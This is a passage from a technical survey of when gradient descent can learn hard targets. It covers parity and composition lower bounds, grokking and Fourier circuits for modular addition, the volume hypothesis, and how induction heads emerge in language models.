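J is the sum of the learning rate times the gradient length over all steps of the junk run. σ is the size of the noise, and m is the batch size. C, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For all parities on n bits, C is 2⁻ⁿ.

A sharper version for parities applies to gradient descent on exact averages. For large enough n, networks of polynomial size reach an accuracy of at most 50% plus 2^(−n/10), even when the number of steps is just below 2^(n/10) and the noise has a variance as small as 2^(−n/10). Gaussian elimination would still work with the same amount of noise in the labels, so the failure comes from how gradient descent uses the data.

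The argument does not work for batches of one example, because 1/m then equals 1 and the bound is too weak to rule anything out.

### Initial alignment

These results concern randomly drawn targets, but they also apply to particular parities if the network's starting weights treat all inputs alike. This is true of a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes all outputs of the previous layer as input, if its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. With 100 input bits, shuffling the inputs can turn any 50-bit parity into any other without changing the distribution of starting weights. A network that usually learned one of these parities would therefore usually learn any of the others. There are about 10²⁹ of them, so the gradient-variance bound implies that the gradient contains almost no signal for any of them.

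Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, turned this reasoning into a condition that can be checked before training. To compute what they call the initial alignment, take the correlation between each neuron's output and the target, square it, average over random starting weights, and keep the largest average across neurons. The alignment is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of n.

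Their theorem concerns the alignment between the target and a single neuron with random Gaussian weights and a suitable activation function, such as a ReLU. If that alignment is negligible, noisy gradient descent cannot learn an extended version of the target even slightly better than chance. This holds for fully connected networks of polynomial size with independent starting weights, trained for a polynomial number of steps.

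The extended version keeps the same labels but adds irrelevant inputs to bring the total to n^(1+ε), for some ε above zero. With n = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network receives 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are irrelevant. The proof requires these extra inputs because its family of targets comes from shuffling the input positions. Shuffling 100 bits doesn't change their parity, but there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose which 100 of 1,000 bits determine the label.

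In some settings, the extension makes the task harder. Abbe and colleagues cite a network with a cosine activation and starting weights of +1 or −1 that can learn the parity of all n bits, but the same parity becomes hard to learn when n irrelevant bits are added. They do not know whether this can happen with Gaussian starting weights. Their theorem therefore rules out learning when the relevant inputs are mixed with many irrelevant ones, but does not settle whether a network can learn the original target.

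### Composing permutations

Parity is an artificial problem, but multi-step reasoning can have the same structure. Suppose a model has to work out when John plays from a text in which John is a quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. It has to combine those two facts with a third that it must already have learned, that quarterbacks play football.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a formal version called k-fold composition in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The input gives k permutations of N items and a starting item. Another k permutations are hidden and stay the same for all examples. The correct output comes from applying the first hidden permutation to the starting item, then the first visible one, then the second hidden one, and so on.

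If k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute the answer exactly. Its first layer combines each hidden permutation with the visible one that follows. The second layer joins these steps into pairs, the third joins the pairs into fours, and each later layer doubles the length.

In principle, learning the hidden permutations takes only about Nk examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 5 items and 16 steps, there are about 2 × 10³³ possible sets of permutations, but 48 answers could carry enough information to distinguish them.

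The difficulty is that a partly correct guess usually reveals nothing. Let mᵢ be the number of items that the guess for the i-th hidden permutation sends to the right place. From the definition of the task, one can work out how often the guess gives the right final answer, beyond the 1/N expected by chance:

(1 − 1/N) · (m₁ − 1)/(N − 1) · (m₂ − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (m_k − 1)/(N − 1).

This is again a product of k factors. If one guessed permutation gets exactly one item right, the product is zero, even if the other 15 permutations are entirely correct. For an unrelated guess with 5 items, each factor is typically 1/4 in size, so the excess over 16 steps is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The excess is much larger close to the solution, reaching half its maximum when the only mistake is swapping two items in one permutation.

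Wang and colleagues proved that, for a statistical query learner, either the number of queries or their precision must grow exponentially with k. With a realistic number of queries, the learner needs a number of examples that is roughly N raised to a power proportional to k.

### Easy examples alongside hard ones

This obstacle disappears if the data also include shorter compositions. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can then learn the task in stages, with compositions of length 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k. It needs about k⁴N⁶ examples, which is polynomial in k and N. In each stage, one more layer learns to join two pieces that the layer below already computes.

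Training on all the lengths at once also works. Until a layer has learned its part, it reads from all positions equally and passes no useful information to the next layer, which therefore receives almost no gradient. As a result, the layers learn in order even though the data is unordered.

The proof uses a simplified transformer with only attention layers. Part of the solution is built in, because some weights are fixed in advance so that each layer writes its result where the next one reads it. But Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on 4-fold composition. It failed to learn from 4-fold examples alone but succeeded with 100,000 examples that mixed lengths 1, 2 and 4, so a solution existed that the failed run did not find.

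### Labels for the intermediate steps

Extra labels can have a similar effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a straight line. The label was +1 if an even number of lines sloped downwards and −1 otherwise. One part of the network scored each image, and a second part combined the scores.

With only the final label, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the training also included a separate target for each image, the same architecture reached a good solution within 2,500 steps. Each subtask was easy alone, but with only the final label, the signal about how to score an image shrinks exponentially with the number of images. With three images, it was already tiny compared with the sampling noise.

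Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that intermediate steps can also make a large parity learnable. They arrange the k hidden bits in a tree. For 16 bits, the tree starts with the products of eight pairs, then combines these into four products of four bits, two of eight and finally the label. Training has log₂ k stages:

1. At first, the network sees all the intermediate products and learns to predict each one from the level below.
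2. The next stage blanks out the products of pairs, so the network has to compute them internally.
3. Each later stage blanks out another level, until only the original bits remain.

Researchers have used a similar gradual removal of written steps to train language models on arithmetic.

The stages turn one hard search into several easy ones. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 30, but each intermediate label in the first stage depends on only two bits, and there are 435 possible pairs. The next level is again a problem with two factors.

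According to the theorem, one gradient step per stage is enough if the batch is slightly larger than n². Huang and colleagues tested the method with a four-layer transformer on 30-bit strings with 16 hidden bits. The loss jumped each time a level disappeared, then quickly returned to nearly zero. By the end, the network reached 100% validation accuracy from the input bits alone, and each layer's attention focused on the two correct inputs for every product.

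This transformer has a lot of help beyond the extra labels. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, and an attention mask stops a position from reading others on its own level. Training also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every step, which prevents later stages from disturbing finished layers. The gates and the mask contain the shape of the tree, but not which bits belong to it. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can find the hidden bits when the intermediate results are available, but not that an ordinary transformer would discover those results without labels.

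### A network that can learn anything learnable

Abbe and Sandon's proof that stochastic gradient descent on neural networks is universal seems to contradict all of these failures. They showed that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of targets from a reasonable number of examples, then gradient descent can train some network of polynomial size, from suitable starting weights, to almost the same accuracy. The same starting weights work for every target in the family. Such a network can learn parity over an unknown subset.

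The proof builds a learning algorithm into the network's starting weights, some of which serve as the algorithm's memory. Each training step uses a single example, and the resulting weight changes update the memory. For parity, the network could carry out Gaussian elimination. The construction tolerates a small error in every weight at every step. With 100 inputs and 1,000 steps, each error can be as large as one ten-millionth.

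Because of this result, any theorem showing that gradient descent on neural networks fails at parity must include conditions on the starting weights, the batches or the noise. But the result does not show that ordinary training succeeds, because someone has to supply special starting weights that a random draw would almost never produce. To apply it to an ordinary run, one would have to show that training first finds weights that implement the learning algorithm, which is the same kind of claim that was already in doubt.

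The construction also depends on details that ordinary training may lack. Large batches average away the information in individual examples, and the proof that noisy gradient descent fails then applies to any starting weights. Abbe and Sandon also proved that training on single examples fails at parity if random noise is added to both the starting weights and the updates, as long as small changes to the weights have only moderate effects on the loss. When the learning rate is small, this noise can be much smaller than the updates.

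The case of a pretrained model is less clear, because its weights are no longer random when further training begins. It may already have learned useful intermediate steps or general methods for finding patterns. Theorems about random starting weights do not rule out such a model learning a task that a new network cannot.

### Why these bounds say little about a single natural task

A bound for a family of functions shows that no single training setup can learn most of them. Some setup could still learn any particular function in the family, because training could start from weights that already compute it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that parity itself is not hard if the subset is known in advance. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. It only has to store whether the number of ones so far is even, and it can use the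 same simple update for every bit.

Applying a family bound to a natural task requires many alternative versions of the task that the untrained network treats alike and that are almost uncorrelated with one another. Shuffling the input bits provides these versions for parity, but it is unclear what they would be for text prediction. Common words, grammar and familiar phrases all help with predicting text before a network can do anything more complicated, so the gradient provides plenty of information from the start.

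The theorems are more useful for identifying which parts of a natural task might be hard. Suppose an ability requires ten steps, and getting nine of them right does not improve any prediction in the training data. Learning that ability then resembles learning a long parity or composition, even if the rest of the task is easy.

### Functions designed to look random

Gaussian elimination can learn parity, even though gradient descent fails to. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions, which are meant to be impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn. A pseudorandom function combines its input with a secret key, and nobody without the key should be able to distinguish its outputs from coin flips in feasible time.

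Such a function is easy to compute with the key. Abbe and Sandon note that a network with about T² neurons and connections can express any computation that takes T steps. A network of feasible size could therefore store the key in its weights and compute the function with zero loss.

If the function is secure, however, no efficient training method can find these weights from examples. If training produced a network that predicted new outputs slightly better than chance, one could distinguish the function from coin flips by training on some of its outputs and testing on others, which would break its security. This argument also covers single-example batches and the specially built universal network. Choosing easier inputs would not help, because the usual definition of security lets the attacker choose the inputs. The argument assumes that secure pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody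 has proved.

Public hash functions, such as SHA-256, turn data of any length into a short string that looks random, but they have no secret key. A programmer can look up the published method and write it into a network's weights. The security argument therefore does not prove that a network cannot learn the function from examples, although there is no known reason to expect ordinary training to find it.

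Inverting a hash function means finding an input that produces a given output, and it is doubtful that a good parameter setting exists for this task. For 128-bit inputs, a network could in principle store a table with 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nobody knows how to build a network of feasible size that inverts a secure hash function, and strong versions of the security assumption imply that there is none. A network's failure to learn inversion is therefore not evidence that gradient descent missed an available solution.

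Pseudorandom generators, which expand a short seed into a long sequence of numbers, can pose either kind of problem. If all the training data come from one seed, a network can store that seed in its weights and compute the number at any position. If every sequence has a new seed, the network must predict the next number from the previous ones, which for a secure generator would require an attack that nobody knows.

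Weak generators may give gradient descent an easier route. A linear congruential generator multiplies the current number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. With a multiplier of 5, an added constant of 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting at 0 is

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then repeats. The numbers alternate between even and odd, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two digits repeat every four steps, and the last three every eight. A network that learns only the first of these patterns can already rule out half of the 16 possible numbers, and each further pattern halves the remainder again. The partial solutions lower the loss, as in a staircase target.

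A generator can remove this advantage by outputting only the leading digits of each number, which take much longer to repeat. Training on smaller values of m could restore some of the advantage, because all the digits then repeat sooner.

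## Modular addition: two settings that fit the same training data

In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, 60 + 70 gives 17. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 60 comes after 59. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs. The network is trained on a fraction of them, such as 30%, and the rest are used to test whether it has learned to add.

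The training loss depends only on the 3,830 pairs in the training set. One parameter setting might add every pair correctly, while another stores the training answers in a lookup table and gives arbitrary answers to the other 8,939 pairs. Both would lower the training loss. There are about 10 to the power 18,000 ways to answer those 8,939 pairs, and all of them fit the training data equally well.

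### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the pairs for division mod 97. It answered nearly all of those pairs correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other pairs hardly improved until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to approach 100%. They named this delay grokking.

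The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For one table, which combines rearrangements of five objects, about 25% to 30% of the entries was just enough for the network to generalise. In that range, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. A small reduction in data can therefore prevent the network from generalising within a fixed number of steps.

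On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the networks memorised the training entries but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds mod 113 after grokking. It uses rotations:

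1. For some whole number k, called a frequency, the network turns a into the angle a · k · 360°/p and does the same for b. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these with the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, which gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each candidate answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what remains. The correct answer leaves a whole number of turns, so it scores 1.
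4. It adds the scores from several frequencies and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

Take p = 7 and the sum 4 + 5. With frequency 1, each unit is 51.4°, so the angles are 205.7° and 257.1°. They add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores with two frequencies are:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
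| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but for p = 113 the correct answer would score 1 and two wrong answers would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6.

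To check this explanation, they removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%.

Later work found the same idea in other settings, but also more variety in the circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing training hyperparameters can produce a different circuit. Some simple networks without attention use every available frequency, which would mean 56 frequencies for p = 113.

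*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks turn modular multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Mod 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3²⁺⁴, or 3⁶, which equals 1. Multiplication had seemed to require a messier algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating networks also grok modular addition and use the same trigonometric identities.

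### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it earlier in training, and they defined two progress measures to do so. Restricted loss measures the error when only the five final frequencies are kept in the output, which shows how well the rotation algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss measures the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network could do from memory alone.

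| Training steps | Loss on training pairs | Loss on other pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network first memorises the training pairs. It then gradually builds the rotation algorithm while its ordinary losses stay flat, which is another case of hidden progress. The sudden improvement comes last, when the network forgets the memorised answers.

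Both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so we can use them to explain a run only after training ends. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a network would grok.

### Weight decay as a selector

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Once the network fits the training pairs, the gradient of the loss is small, so weight decay has more influence. The rotation algorithm fits the pairs as well as memorisation does but with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

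Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is the average of the two inputs. If the inputs are equal in every training example, any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The weights 3 and −2 do, for example, but for the inputs 4 and 2 they give 8 instead of 3.

The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent alone never changes their difference. With weight decay of strength λ, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), and both weights approach one half. The difference falls to 1% of its starting value in about 460 units of time if λ is 0.01, and in about 4,600 if λ is 0.001.

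Weight decay gives the right answer here only because averaging needs the smallest weights. If the correct rule were to copy the first input, the training data would be the same and weight decay would still select the average.

In the experiments, too, weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularisation, the general name for such pressures towards simpler solutions. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) also reports that every regularised model grokked and no unregularised model did.

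But Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that instabilities in the optimiser can act as regularisation. In Power and colleagues' other experiments, though, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explained the delay by comparing training loss and test loss at different overall weight sizes. Training loss is typically low for all sufficiently large weights, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into that range. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

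Weight decay pushes training towards small weights as well as low training loss, so we have to compare both to predict which solution training will favour.

### When the smallest weights generalise

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked when a preference for small weights is enough to select a general solution. Among the settings that fit the training pairs by a fixed margin, they considered all those with the smallest possible weights. For modular addition with a fixed fraction of pairs used for training, they proved that even the worst of these settings gets nearly all the other pairs right as p grows.

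The proof first constructs a network that adds every pair correctly with fairly small weights. Any smallest-weight solution must have weights at least as small. It then shows that there are too few networks with such small weights for one of them to match a random selection of pairs while getting many of the others wrong.

Gu and colleagues also considered random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. An addition table has this property too, but a random Latin square has no simple rule that connects its entries. They proved that no learner, given only some of the entries of large random squares, can reliably fill in a fixed share of the missing ones.

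Experiments with 97 symbols used addition tables whose rows, columns and symbols had been shuffled. One shuffled table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, but for the network, shuffling only renames the symbols. All 30 runs on shuffled addition tables memorised first and then generalised. The 24 runs on randomly assembled Latin squares fitted their training entries but got less than 0.14% of the other entries right.

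The theorem does not guarantee that a training run reaches the smallest weights. With 64 symbols and 30% of the pairs, only three of six runs on ordinary modular addition reached 99% accuracy. The theorem also concerns large p, so it does not establish how much data a table of this size needs.

### A network that cannot memorise

If a network cannot represent a lookup table, fitting the training data can require finding the general rule. Kam, Cadet and colleagues studied such a case in a July 2026 preprint, *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*. Their networks are holomorphic, which here means that they use complex numbers and each hidden neuron raises a weighted sum of its two inputs to a fixed power k.

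The inputs already represent numbers as angles. Each number a becomes a point on a circle at angle a · 360°/97, written as a complex number. Multiplying two such points adds their angles. With k = 2, two hidden neurons can therefore compute modular addition:

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂.

A network with k = 2 can only combine x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², whatever its width. These three terms have only three coefficients, too few to memorise the answers to thousands of training pairs separately. In general there are k + 1 coefficients. For tasks of the form ma + nb with small whole numbers m and n, the network can represent the answer exactly when m + n = k.

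Kam and colleagues tested 39 tasks with five values of k and three seeds each, or 585 runs in all. Their theory predicted that the network could represent the task in 75 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. Accuracy on training pairs and other pairs rose together, with no grokking. The remaining run, on a + 5b with k = 6, succeeded when they trained it longer and limited the size of the updates.

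The other 510 runs all failed because their networks could not represent their tasks. The evidence about gradient descent therefore comes from the 75 runs in which the network could represent its task, and nearly all of those succeeded.

The angle encoding already contains part of the solution, so Kam and colleagues also let networks learn their own encoding, starting from random angles. This allowed the networks to represent more tasks, and they learned 38 of the 39 at every value of k. The exception was multiplication, which these networks cannot represent under any encoding. Finding the encoding took time. The networks had solved 90% of the representable cases by step 3,800 for k = 2 and by step 7,900 for k = 6.

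An ordinary ReLU network memorised all 39 tasks, and on the harder ones it generalised thousands of steps later. Kam and colleagues then added a narrow layer that all the information in the network had to pass through. With a width of 1 or 2, the network could not fit the training data. With 4 or 8, it memorised the data but did not generalise within 50,000 steps, and from 16 upwards it memorised first and generalised later. They did not establish whether a general solution exists at widths 4 and 8, so training may have failed to find one, or the layer may have been too narrow to allow one.

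These results come from a single preprint on tasks mod 97, with powers no higher than 6. The high success rate comes from unusually restricted networks, so it may not apply to large networks with room to memorise.

### Drawing weights at random

The volume hypothesis can be used to predict which kind of solution training will find when several fit the data. It holds that the fitting settings that generalise occupy much more volume than those that do not. If so, weights drawn at random until some fit the training data would usually generalise too. If gradient descent chose among fitting settings in the same way, it would almost always find a memorising solution when those were common and general ones were rare.

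*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis mathematically for matrix factorisation. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements, using a model that multiplies several weight matrices together. The target table has low rank, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row.

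Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 as the first number in its second row. If the table has rank one, the missing number must be 6. But many other tables match the three known numbers, and a wide enough model can represent them all.

As the width grows, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent draws from a bell curve, so getting three entries right gives less and less information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in the limit, random drawing does no better on the unmeasured entries than a single draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, any difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

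Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem that gradient descent can still recover the table with high probability in two-layer linear models, given suitable measurements and very small starting weights. They describe the combined results as the first proof of a case where random drawing generalises worse than gradient descent.

Increasing the depth has the opposite effect on random drawing. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so most products that match the three known numbers also have a fourth number near 6. If each draw is rescaled to a fixed overall size, the chance of poor generalisation falls in proportion to one over the depth. This result is a theorem that assumes a linear model, a rank-one target and suitable measurements.

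In experiments on five-by-five tables with 15 measurements, gradient descent generalised well across the tested widths and depths, though less well with one activation function that the theory doesn't cover. Random drawing generalised less well as width increased and better as depth increased.

The width theorem fixes in advance how closely a random draw must fit the measurements, so it leaves open whether random drawing would generalise under a stricter requirement at each width.

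The wide case shows that gradient descent can find a rare setting even when common settings have equal loss. Low-rank tables make up a vanishing share of the random draws that fit the training data, yet gradient descent finds them from small starting weights. In the deep case, the same kind of solution is no longer rare among the draws that fit. Predicting whether gradient descent will find a given setting therefore requires accounting for the architecture, the starting weights and the path of training.

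### How the advantage changes with more data

Experiments on image classification had produced conflicting results about the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative results came from training sets of at most 32 images and the positive ones from much larger sets. They tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1.

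Drawing weights until a network fits hundreds of images would take far too long. Instead, Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics that explores settings of different accuracy and estimates how many there are of each kind. From this they worked out how well a typical perfect fit would classify new images. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Difference in percentage points |
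|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank with more data but had not disappeared at 600 images. The networks were small and, unlike ordinary networks, their weights could take only two values.

In grokking, training can stay for a long time among settings that generalise badly, even when they are not the most common. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which generalising settings occupied more volume than memorising ones, yet the optimiser remained in the memorising region for a long period. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak gradients, which make the weights move slowly once the training loss has fallen. A run that stops during this period ends with a memorising solution, even though a random draw among the settings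 that fit the training data would more often generalise.

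## Copying in language models: a skill that arrives suddenly and not in every run

A language model trains on ordinary text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). One of the simplest skills that lower this loss is copying. When a passage repeats something from earlier in the text, the earlier continuation is a good guess for what comes next. Researchers know which parts of a transformer do this and have watched them form in many runs, so copying tests the three-step argument on a task closer to real use than parity or modular addition.

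### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

A transformer moves information between positions in the text through attention heads. For every position, a head computes how much to read from each earlier position. Copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a model splits the surname Dursley into "Durs" and "ley", and the name has occurred once before. When the text reaches "Durs" again, the circuit works as follows:

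1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head makes every position read from the one before it. The position of the first "ley" therefore holds a record that "Durs" preceded it.
2. In the later layer, an induction head compares the current token, "Durs", with these records and finds the match at "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" towards the output, which makes it more likely as the next token.

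The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training.

A group at Anthropic described induction heads in small two-layer transformers in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before then, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the models typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the 50th. The change left a visible bump in the total loss. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had no bump.

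Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could match on a blend of the current token and the one before it. One-layer models then improved in the same way, and deeper models improved earlier. This suggests that the need to coordinate two layers holds the skill back in ordinary models.

Removing induction heads from small trained models made only of attention layers eliminated nearly all the benefit they got from earlier text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the test on larger models, using synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, while one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. For large models on ordinary text, the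 evidence from Olsson and colleagues is only correlational, and some other mechanism may have formed during the same period of training.

### Why either head alone lowers the loss little

An induction head matches against records left by a previous-token head, so it has nothing to match without them. If there is no induction head, no other part of the network uses those records. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presume that neither head is useful alone and test how the parts interact.

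Two-layer transformers were trained on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters with a label after each, then one of the characters again, and the network has to give its label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the network can only find the answer by copying it from the sequence. With five possible labels, random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% by guessing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a long time, and then rose to 99.99%.

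To find what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the circuit supplied ready-made from the first step. They identified three interacting parts: looking back (the previous-token head), matching and copying.

| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Looking back | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
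| Copying | Looking back and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Looking back and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Looking back and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

The plateau nearly disappears when only one part remains to be learned. The product of k weights in the opening section behaves the same way, and Singh and colleagues use a version with three factors to explain their results. The parts also respond to different features of the data, since matching took longer to learn with more kinds of character and copying took longer with more labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying slower to learn.

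Spare capacity also affected the timing. The second layer had eight heads, and several became strong induction heads. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of the eight active, each network still learned the task, but later than the full network did.

### A small clue for each part in turn

An induction head is easier to find than a product of three hidden bits, though it would be just as hard if its three parts were useless until all of them worked. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows why in a simplified transformer. The input is a list of N items with their labels, followed by a repeat of one item. The paper proves that, if all weights start at zero, training on the exact average loss can move them along only 19 directions, however large the network is. In experiments, three of these directions accounted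 for the finished induction head, one each for looking back, matching and copying. Training only those three gave almost the same loss curve.

All three weights start at zero. The looking-back weight affects the output only through the matching weight, and the matching weight only through the copying weight, so at first the loss has a slope only in the copying weight. That slope exists because a head that reads equally from all 2N + 1 positions already picks up a small share of the correct label. Once the copying weight has grown, better matching lowers the loss a little, and after that so does looking back. This resembles a staircase target, except that the slope at the early steps gets weaker as the context grows.

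Muşat and colleagues proved that the three weights always emerge in the same order and that the total time grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the context takes about four times the training. The proof covers gradient flow with only these three weights free to change, so it gives a reason to expect delays in long contexts but doesn't predict how many steps a real language model would need.

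### Ten seeds for each size of model

The evidence so far explains why copying arrives late and suddenly, but whether it arrives at all can depend on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

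The test gives a model a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token. The model passes if it ranks the missing token first. Some of the smaller models never passed in 143,000 training steps, although others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds passed. Larger models passed earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

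Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a skill that sometimes fails to appear. If the true success rate were 75%, all ten runs would still succeed about 6% of the time.

For the small models, the successful seeds show that the architecture can represent the skill, but not that acquiring it would have lowered the total loss of the failed runs. A small network has limited capacity, so a run that copies well may predict something else badly. The test also uses a single string, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model can start to pass at different times on different strings. Fairly early in training, even small models learned to complete a word that had already appeared in the text. The failed runs therefore could not continue this particular string, but they may well have had some induction heads.

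Two other tests gave similar results. In one, the model must predict the next entry in a numbered list. In the other, it must name the recipient in a sentence about two people, such as Mary when John is the giver. Even models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) often lacked the second skill in most seeds.

### Moving attention patterns into an earlier model

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved copy of a model that passed with the one just before it to find out what had changed. They gave both copies the same text, recorded one head's attention pattern in the later copy, and substituted it for the same head's pattern in the earlier copy. They measured how much this raised the earlier copy's probability for the correct token.

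After trying every head, they transplanted the patterns of the 16 most effective ones together. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies, and transplanting fewer recovered less. Before the change, the important heads read almost equally from all positions. Afterwards, some read from the previous token and others from the token to be copied.

The earlier copy could thus already produce the right answer once its heads read from the right places. But the transplant makes success more likely in two ways. The transplanted patterns come from a model that has already located the answer in the same text, and the heads are selected because they help most on that example. In the largest models, however, the important heads for two different strings overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would, so the result does not depend entirely on one example.

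### Parities of three cells out of sixteen

Nobody knows the best attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task where the best pattern is known. The network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. Each output bit has its own set of three, which stays fixed throughout a run, so each is a separate sparse parity problem.

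A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task in jumps, and at each jump the loss on one output bit fell to nearly zero. In the jump examined closely, two heads switched at the same moment from attending everywhere to attending to the correct cells for that bit. Runs with different seeds learned the 16 output bits in different orders and at different times.

The task became much harder with longer rows and with subsets of medium size:

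| Cells in the row | Ways to choose 3 cells | Ways to choose half the cells | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 70 | Learned for every subset size |
| 16 | 560 | 12,870 | Learned for small and large subsets, poorly near half |
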